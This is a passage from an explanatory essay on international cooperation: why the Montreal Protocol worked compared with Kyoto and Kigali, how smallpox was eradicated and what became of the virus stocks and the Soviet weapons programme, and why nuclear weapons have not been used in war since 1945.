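Benedick gives much of the credit to science, although he also stresses public opinion, American leadership and skilful UN diplomacy. Scientists from several countries had developed a shared understanding of the danger, and he thinks their close cooperation with officials made agreement possible. Events after 1987 support his view, since each stricter deadline followed worse measurements. The 1970s and early 1980s support it less well, because the basic theory was available from 1974 but governments did not agree on international limits for more than a decade.

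Another explanation is that the treaty succeeded because DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to gain from it. In September 1986 an American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs, because its members feared that the United States would otherwise regulate them while their European rivals stayed unregulated. DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the more expensive replacements.

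DuPont's conduct doesn't fit very well with the story that it had long planned to profit from a ban. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 because customers had no reason to pay more for them. In early March 1988, when three senators reminded its chairman of the 1975 promise, he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The scientific panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company with such a plan would probably have moved sooner.

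In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that the treaty drove the development of CFC substitutes more than the reverse. Once firms knew that cuts were coming, they looked harder for alternatives. The technology panel brought together engineers from the industries that used CFCs, and they found that many uses were easier to replace than anyone had claimed. Electronics companies, for example, had described CFC solvents as essential for cleaning circuit boards, but within a few years many were washing the boards with water or soldering them in a way that left nothing to clean. Each discovery made a tighter limit easier to accept, and the tighter limit led firms to search for more alternatives. Parson also argues that authoritative joint assessments narrowed what opponents could credibly dispute, whereas they could always dispute scattered research findings.

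Sunstein's explanation, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), is that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. He compares official estimates for Montreal with estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty:

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
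| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them generations ahead, so the estimate depends heavily on how analysts value future lives. But even if the United States had acted alone, its estimated benefit was about 65 times the cost, so acting would have been worthwhile even if that estimate was much too high. These figures help explain why Ronald Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, overruled the sceptics in his administration and backed a strong treaty.

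This account explains American leadership better than it explains why nearly everyone else joined. A small country's own CFCs barely affect the ozone layer, and it is protected by other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that the designers of the treaty solved this problem. His reasoning can be put in a simplified form. Let *b* be what a country gains from the ozone that its own cuts save, and *c* what those cuts cost it. Left to itself, the country makes the cuts only if *b* > *c*. If staying out also means losing trade worth *t*(*n*) with the *n* countries that have joined, it does better to join when

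*b* + *t*(*n*) > *c*.

A country outside the agreement loses more trade as more countries join. Past some point, every remaining country is better off joining, even if *b* is close to zero. If a poor country would still lose by joining, payments from the fund can make up the difference. The threat to stop trading with outsiders was also believable, because carrying it out protected members' own companies from being undercut.

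South Korea, which made CFCs and exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and members hardly ever had to carry out their threat to restrict trade. Barrett's account predicts both outcomes. But by then alternatives to CFCs had become cheaper and the fund was paying out, so we can't tell from the timing how much the trade rule achieved on its own.

The explanations are partly compatible. Scientific findings raised the expected benefit of protecting the ozone layer, new technology lowered the cost, and the trade rule and the fund made an agreement that was already good for rich countries worthwhile for other countries too. The disagreement is about which of these factors another treaty could do without.

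### The comparison with Kyoto

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, ten years after the Montreal Protocol, which served as a model. Developed countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada withdrew. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, some because Soviet-era industry had collapsed and some by buying emission credits. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

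Scientific agreement, however useful, was not enough to produce an effective treaty at Kyoto. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already concluded in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. The delegates at Montreal arguably had less direct evidence of harm, yet their treaty worked.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also differed from the Montreal Protocol in many other ways. A small number of chemical companies made the world's CFCs, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and no substitute was then ready at a similar price. Montreal's limits took effect later for developing countries, while Kyoto set no limits for them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto did not restrict its members' trade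 with countries that stayed out. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in a later period, but could avoid this by refusing a target for that period.

We can't tell from Kyoto which condition was decisive, because so many were missing at once. A stricter trade rule might have kept countries in, or they might have refused to sign a treaty that contained one. Barrett himself doubts that governments would have carried out trade penalties over carbon, because nearly every product takes energy to make.

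The Kigali Amendment is a more informative comparison because it applies Montreal's methods to a climate problem. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted to replace CFCs and which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries committed under the amendment to cut HFC consumption by 80% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that almost all parties have met their initial targets and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

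Countries can therefore reach agreement even when the harm to the climate is distant and shared. Like CFCs, HFCs have few producers and available substitutes, and American manufacturers supported the amendment. The ban on trade with countries outside it doesn't start until 2033, so countries made the early cuts before the ban took effect, although governments knew it was coming. This evidence favours the explanations based on cost and technology, but it can't completely separate them from treaty design, because Kigali's negotiators inherited a working fund, expert panels and thirty years of trust.

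### The damage avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated what the treaty prevented. They used a computer model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, heating by sunlight and winds affect one another. In one simulation, which ran to 2065, unregulated production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

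By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Severe polar losses became year-round instead of occurring only in spring. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and ozone there fell almost to zero within about five years. By 2060 skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

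The simulated damage is greater than what the treaty alone prevented, because the simulation assumes no spray-can bans and no response to the disappearing ozone for decades. Real governments would presumably have acted eventually, though later and at greater cost. The 2022 edition of the scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, summarised by NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, describes similar growth of 3–3.5% a year as an extreme scenario. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and cutting them avoids about 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century compared with that scenario.

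A smaller estimate, closer to what has been observed, comes from Newman, who calculated that the 2026 ozone hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak (NOAA, 2026). The hole's average area that season was 9.6 million square miles.

Governments also had time to act partly because of luck. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and industry had not chosen chlorine for its effect on ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world could have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause.

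### The CFC-11 emissions

Rivals who make an agreement need a way to verify, without relying on trust, that everyone is keeping it. Countries report their own production and trade to the Ozone Secretariat. By 2010, those reports showed that CFC production had almost ended.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but they judged that leaks could not easily explain the increase and that somebody was probably making the gas again.

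Two lines of investigation led to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers there, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to show that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase in emissions. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. In 2021 two research groups reported that emissions had dropped sharply, and that by 2019 the global total was back near its level before the rise.

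The violation was large, but the official reports gave no sign of it. Scientists running their own measurement programmes detected it about five years after it began, located much of it and saw it stop. They could trace the gas only because the factories were upwind of existing stations, and much of the world has no station nearby. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas for which measurements in the air still imply higher emissions than countries report, and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

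### Recovery

Because CFCs last so long, the ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than governments cut production. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the time before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in these years if countries kept to their current policies:

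| Region | Projected return to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Most of the world | around 2040 |
| Arctic | around 2045 |
| Antarctic | around 2066 |

The next edition's executive summary is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report as due at the end of 2026. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, November 2026) reports researchers' estimate that the Antarctic hole will recover in the 2070s.

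As with deaths in air crashes, we can learn little about the trend from a single year's ozone hole. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a wide area of the stratosphere cold.

An exemption in the original rules may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Governments let factories keep using CFCs and similar chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators had assumed only 0.5% of this feedstock would leak and its production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from their study that feedstock use has instead grown by 163% since 2000. The leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

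The work still costs money. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's technology panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

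## How was smallpox eradicated?

A smallpox vaccine existed long before governments agreed to eradicate the disease, whereas they agreed to give up CFCs before industry had substitutes for all of them. Jenner introduced the vaccine in 1796, using material from cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. Governments did not agree to use vaccination to end smallpox worldwide until 1959.

An enormous number of people died because of the delay. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, gives an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century alone. Small (2011), in *Smallpox*, a review of two memoirs of the campaign, puts the toll above half a billion. The estimates probably differ so much because the worst-affected countries kept poor records.

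The fullest account of how smallpox ended is *Smallpox and its Eradication*, the official World Health Organization (WHO) history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues. Several of them had worked on the campaign, so they knew it well but were not independent judges of it. The last chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, explains that many governments could not keep up vaccination for long enough, and that vaccinations often failed in hot climates. Countries with working health services did better. The Soviet Union made vaccination compulsory in 1919 and was free of the disease by 1936, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The other industrialised countries followed by the 1950s, but they had to keep vaccinating because travellers kept bringing the virus back.

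### A resolution without a budget

At the 1958 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed that all countries eradicate smallpox together. The Assembly approved the plan in 1959. About 60% of the world's population then lived in areas where smallpox was endemic, meaning it spread continuously.

The assembly provided no special funds. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer working on smallpox at its headquarters and four or five in the field. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the plan relied on national campaigns and donated vaccine, and a campaign against malaria competed for attention. In Brazil and parts of Africa, most patients had variola minor, a mild form that killed about one in a hundred, so health ministries had more urgent problems.

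Historians disagree about how much progress was made in these years. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, reject the usual account that the campaign gained strength only in the mid-1960s, after the United States began to support a programme in western Africa. Estimated case numbers support their view. Cases worldwide fell from about 50 million a year in the early 1950s to 10–15 million by 1967, so most of the decline came before the best-known part of the campaign. But both figures are rough, and in 1966 smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion people.

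That year the assembly voted $2.4 million a year for an intensified programme to eradicate smallpox in ten years. The budget passed by a very narrow margin. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who directed the programme, later recalled that WHO's director-general expected it to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would share the blame.

### Why smallpox could be eradicated

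Several features of the virus made eradication realistic. It lived only in people, so it could not return from an animal population. Survivors were almost always immune for life and did not carry the virus afterwards. People with no medical training could easily recognise the rash, and those infected without symptoms did not pass the virus on. *Lessons and Benefits* notes that no other human infection combines all these features.

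The vaccine had also improved. By the 1950s, manufacturers could freeze-dry it on a large scale, which let it survive for weeks in tropical heat without a refrigerator. From the late 1960s, vaccinators used a two-pronged needle that held a drop of vaccine between its prongs and needed only about a quarter as much as older methods. One dose protected people for years. It left a visible mark on the skin, so a supervisor could walk through a village and check who had received it.

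### The 80% target

WHO initially told countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people. A standard formula shows why that might be enough. Let *R*₀ be the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune and people mix at random, the patient infects only *R*₀(1 − *v*) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which requires

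*v* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

If *R*₀ is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. In 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that *R*₀ for smallpox was between 3.5 and 6, which puts the threshold between 71% and 83%.

But people don't mix at random. Suppose vaccinators reach everyone in four villages out of five and nobody in the fifth. Average coverage is 80%, but a patient in the fifth village still infects five people. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a comparison of smallpox with malaria, gives a real example from Central Java. A 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of the province's 23 million people, but the province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people they had missed. Elsewhere, teams raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to find.

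### Foege's discovery in Nigeria

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor and former missionary, was working on the new programme in eastern Nigeria when he heard of a suspected outbreak. He had too little vaccine to protect the whole area. He asked missionaries with two-way radios to send runners to nearby villages and report any cases. His team then vaccinated people in the affected villages and in the places where patients' relatives or trips to market were most likely to spread the virus next.

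The outbreak stopped, and the team used the same method across the region. By mid-1967 it could find no more smallpox in eastern Nigeria, although vaccinators had reached fewer than half of the people there.

This does not contradict the formula. The method, called surveillance and containment, gives a second way to reduce the number of people each patient infects. If isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts prevents a share *c* of the remaining infections, each patient infects about

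*R*₀(1 − *v*)(1 − *c*).

With an *R*₀ of 5 and half the population immune, each patient would infect 2.5 people, and the outbreak would shrink if containment prevented more than 60% of those infections. The teams had time to do this because a newly infected person usually felt well for 10–14 days and was not yet infectious, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure often prevented the disease.

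The Nigerian result alone was weak evidence, because Foege had no comparison region and smallpox usually declined there in the rainy season. But teams repeated it elsewhere. In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries became free of smallpox within two years of the programme's start in January 1967. These countries ran mass vaccination at the same time, so the figure doesn't show what containment achieved by itself.

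### The last ten years

Containment depended on finding cases, and official reports missed most of them. T. J. Ramaiah, who studied what smallpox cost India, assumed that the country was reporting only about 2% of its cases in 1967. When workers searched the villages, they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. At one point, more than 150,000 people were searching for cases in India alone. It was also hard to persuade Indian health authorities that containment worked better than mass vaccination, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a history of the strategy's African origins.

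The programme also had serious setbacks. Refugees brought smallpox back to Bangladesh in 1972, after its war of independence, and the same year WHO confirmed that the disease had become endemic again in Iran and Iraq. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that some teams in the final campaigns in South Asia broke into houses and vaccinated people by force.

India, Nepal and Bangladesh stopped transmission in 1975. Ethiopia followed in August 1976, but by then the virus had crossed into Somalia, where workers identified more than 3,000 cases. The last natural case, on 26 October 1977, came less than ten months after the programme's ten-year deadline. The patient was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the port of Merca.

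No country could safely stop vaccinating unless it believed that every other country was free of smallpox, and some governments had hidden cases. WHO therefore sent commissions of independent scientists to countries where the disease had been endemic, at least two years after the last known case. In early 1974 Indonesia told its commission that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most countries visited later did the same. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries before the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

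### What it cost

The programme had cost about $300 million by the end of 1979, or about $23 million a year. Roughly $98 million came from international sources and $200 million from the affected countries. In 1967 alone, smallpox had cost the world more than $1,350 million in vaccination, medical care and the lost earnings of those who died. WHO had about 50 staff on the programme in 1967 and later just over 100, while national governments employed nearly everyone else.

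Even so, donors were slow to pay. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the WHO history, reproduces a July 1975 estimate that the programme needed $1.56 million beyond its regular WHO budget for 1976 but had only $345,000. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson wrote that he could not fund the work there past April or May. Fenner and colleagues concluded that success was uncertain even in the final months. Several national programmes succeeded only narrowly, some because of unplanned political events.

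### Why the superpowers helped each other

The Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, many of them to India and other Asian countries. The United States paid for most of the work in western and central Africa. The two countries did this during the Vietnam War, while they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

The United States and the Soviet Union both gained when smallpox was eliminated in other countries. A traveller from India had started an outbreak in Moscow in the winter of 1959–60, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union had eliminated the disease. In 1968 the United States spent about $150 million protecting itself from smallpox, and nine Americans died from complications of the vaccine. After eradication, the United States saved the equivalent of its entire contribution to the programme every 26 days. Because one infected country could reinfect the rest,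 each had reason to welcome the other's help.

The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted influence in newly independent countries, and donating vaccine was a cheap way to win it. Neither had to reveal a secret, close an industry or give up a weapon. Smallpox eradication is therefore an encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China, but cooperation was easier then than it would be if each side feared falling behind.

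### The failure against malaria

The World Health Assembly began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955. Workers sprayed the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting, and treated patients with chloroquine. In its early years, this campaign had far more money and staff than the smallpox campaign. It eliminated malaria from much of Europe and parts of the Americas and Asia, but planners had excluded most of tropical Africa from the start. In 1969 the assembly gave up eradication as a near-term goal.

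| | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | People only | People and mosquitoes |
| Infected people without symptoms | Did not spread it | Often spread it |
| Immunity after an infection | Usually lifelong | Partial, and fades |
| Main tool | A vaccine that protected for years | Insecticide that workers had to renew about every six months |
| Resistance | None that mattered | Mosquitoes to DDT, parasites to chloroquine |

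Malaria can also spread much more easily. David Smith and colleagues estimated in 2007 that *R*₀ in 121 African populations ranged from about 1 to more than 3,000, with a median of 115. At the median, the formula gives a threshold above 99%, and there was no malaria vaccine at the time.

Gains against malaria could disappear quickly. Sri Lanka cut its cases to 17 in 1963 and then stopped spraying, and in 1968 and 1969 it had more than half a million. A country that had eliminated smallpox, by contrast, could lose that gain only if someone brought the virus back.

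WHO coordinated the smallpox and malaria campaigns in overlapping years and worked with many of the same governments, so biology probably explains much of the difference in outcome. Management also mattered, because the malaria planners relied on a standard method and neglected research, while the smallpox staff kept changing their methods as they learned. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* concludes that smallpox eradication would have failed without the field and laboratory research done alongside it.

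The malaria failure also made it harder for Henderson's staff to raise money for the smallpox programme, because some aid agencies had decided never to fund another eradication campaign.

### Birmingham, 1978

In August 1978, ten months after Maalin fell ill, Janet Parker became ill with smallpox in England. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham and worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. An official inquiry suggested that the virus had travelled through a ventilation duct, but a court was not persuaded, and nobody has established how it reached Parker.

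Dozens of laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s. After Parker's death, WHO pressed them harder to destroy their samples or hand them over. By 1984 only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

### The Soviet weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat.

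In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

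Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, wrote that the Soviet military had kept tonnes of smallpox virus ready for use in weapons. He is the main source for the quantity, but other former insiders have confirmed the smallpox work. The government that had proposed eradicating smallpox was therefore preparing to use it against people who would no longer be immune because of eradication. Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could show the other that it was not cheating.

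Outsiders detected the illegal CFC-11 emissions within about five years because the gas drifted to their instruments, but a weapons laboratory that doesn't leak gives off no such signal. *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) reports an American intelligence assessment that Russia probably still hides some smallpox virus for military use.

### The two remaining stocks

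The official collections of smallpox virus are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at a Russian state laboratory called VECTOR, near Novosibirsk. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* recounts that the World Health Assembly resolved in 1996 that both should be destroyed in 1999. The Assembly has postponed the destruction ever since.

Those who want to destroy the stocks argue that scientists have already sequenced the virus and can make vaccines without it. An accident in either laboratory could start an epidemic among people who have no immunity. Others want to keep them, arguing that researchers need live virus to test drugs and diagnostic tools, and that other samples may exist. In 2014 staff at a government laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow.

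In 2024, the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks of smallpox virus, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* schedules the next review for 2029 or sooner. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) record member states' view that research on the virus has helped with outbreaks of mpox, a related disease.

WHO inspects each laboratory about every two years. Its *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and to the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The United States admitted the inspectors even though it had completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing there that needed immediate correction. These inspections cover only the two declared collections, so they cannot reveal a hidden one.

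In 2018 Canadian researchers published a paper reporting that they had synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Critics objected that the work could help someone recreate smallpox. If that is possible, destroying the last samples would not guarantee that the virus was gone for good. CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak* describes experts' concern that the United States could not quickly provide enough tests, vaccines and treatments if smallpox returned.

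## Why have nuclear weapons not been used in war since 1945?

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Many people expected otherwise. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes his forecast and argues that non-use was never inevitable.

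The nuclear powers have relied largely on mutual restraint, in which each holds back as long as the others do. Nuclear weapons are harder to make in secret than biological weapons, because producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium usually takes large plants. Governments have therefore been able to check at least some of their nuclear promises to one another. By contrast, the Soviet Union could secretly break its promise on biological weapons because nobody inspected its laboratories.

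### Use, spread and numbers

People who call the nuclear record a success may mean that nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945, that few countries have them, or that the number of warheads has fallen. These are separate outcomes, and only the first has been fully achieved so far.

President Kennedy (1963) gave the best-known warning about the spread of nuclear weapons in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, when four countries had them. He said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. But Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban, so the low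 number doesn't show that he was wrong to worry.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates how many warheads each country had at the beginning of 2026. Most governments keep the real numbers secret.

| Country | First test | Warheads available for use | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
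| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83% from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, mostly in the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), that was the ninth annual increase in a row.

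A single cause probably can't explain why nuclear weapons have not been used, how large arsenals have been and which countries have acquired them, because the three outcomes have not changed together. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war during the four decades when arsenals were growing to 70,300 warheads, and Pakistan and North Korea carried out their first tests after arsenals had begun to shrink.

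### Explanations of non-use

Suppose a government is considering a nuclear attack. Let *g* be what it would gain by using a nuclear weapon instead of ordinary ones, *p* the chance that someone retaliates with nuclear weapons, and *d* the damage they would do. Let *t* be all the other costs of breaking with non-use, such as lost allies, public anger and the leader's own revulsion. In this simplified picture, the government holds back if

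*g* < *pd* + *t*.

According to deterrence theory, the expected damage from retaliation has kept nuclear states from using their weapons. Once the superpowers had missiles on submarines, which a surprise attack would probably miss, neither could expect to disarm the other by striking first. Any gain would have been tiny compared with the loss of the attacker's own cities.

Tannenwald argues that a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is unacceptable, grew up after 1945 and changed what leaders were willing to consider. In an earlier article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she traces it to a worldwide protest movement, Cold War power politics and pressure from countries without the weapons. She claims that the record of non-use can't be explained without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it, and she accepts that luck played a part.

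A third explanation is that governments usually had little to gain from using nuclear weapons. The weapons are very good at destroying cities, but few wars since 1945 gave a government much reason to do that. The political scientist John Mueller goes further in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), arguing that the industrial countries had lost interest in fighting major wars at all, so nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the peace between them. His argument is harder to apply to the many smaller wars that those countries did fight.

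### Wars against countries without the bomb

Those smaller wars are the best test of the three explanations. When the enemy has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them, *p* is close to zero and the condition becomes roughly *g* < *t*. Deterrence then explains very little, so the choice is between the other two explanations.

The Korean War is an imperfect case because China and North Korea had the Soviet Union as an ally. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) recounts that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the war. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained in 1953 that people drew a false distinction between atomic weapons and other weapons. So the taboo already existed in some form, but senior officials wanted to get rid of it. They also worried about Soviet retaliation, opposition from allies and a shortage of suitable targets, so the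 case gives some support to every explanation.

In Vietnam, American aircraft dropped ordinary bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and the United States still failed to win. Four scientists who advised the Pentagon studied the nuclear option in 1967 and found military reasons against it. They estimated that replacing the bombing campaign against North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year, because the targets were small and scattered. They also warned that the Soviet Union or China might supply the guerrillas with nuclear weapons, and that American bases would be much easier targets than jungle trails. But when President Nixon raised the idea again in 1972, his adviser Henry Kissinger told him it would be too much, which fits Tannenwald's account better than a military explanation does.

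Tannenwald considers the 1991 Gulf War particularly hard to explain by deterrence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and she argues that a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against its troops in the desert without killing many civilians. Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, had his staff look into this, and wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single dispersed division would have taken a considerable number of small weapons. The American-led coalition was also winning easily without them. Their limited usefulness therefore probably explains more than Tannenwald allows, although President Bush had privately ruled out nuclear weapons before the fighting started.

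Two other wars are weaker evidence. Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982 with conventional forces, so it did not need nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989 without using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, but its enemies were guerrillas spread across mountains, and few records of its leaders' discussions are public.

In its ongoing war in Ukraine, Russia has suffered very heavy losses against a country with no nuclear weapons, and its leaders have repeatedly hinted that they might use theirs. In late 2022 the United States privately warned Moscow of severe consequences, and Xi Jinping, China's president, publicly opposed any nuclear use. Russia could therefore have expected a nuclear strike to lose it its most important partner and perhaps to bring a conventional attack by NATO. Its leaders had these reasons to hold back even if none of them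 felt any revulsion at using nuclear weapons.

It is generally hard to tell from outside whether leaders observe the taboo because using nuclear weapons seems wrong to them or only because others would punish it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, treated non-use largely as a convention that countries had good reason to preserve, since one exception would make the next more likely. The United States has especially good reason to preserve it, because its non-nuclear forces are so strong.

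Public opinion seems to be a weaker barrier to nuclear use than the word "taboo" suggests. In a 2015 survey experiment, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill about 20,000 Americans. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even when it would kill two million civilians. Leaders who know more about the consequences may be more reluctant, but the survey result is a reason to doubt that voters would always restrain them.

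Deterrence remains the strongest explanation for why nuclear-armed countries haven't used the weapons against each other, though it hasn't always kept them from fighting. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that India attacked Pakistani bases with likely nuclear roles in May 2025 and that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

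### The Baruch Plan

The first and most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It would punish violators, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to block the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

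Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then agree on controls. The Americans would therefore have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly.

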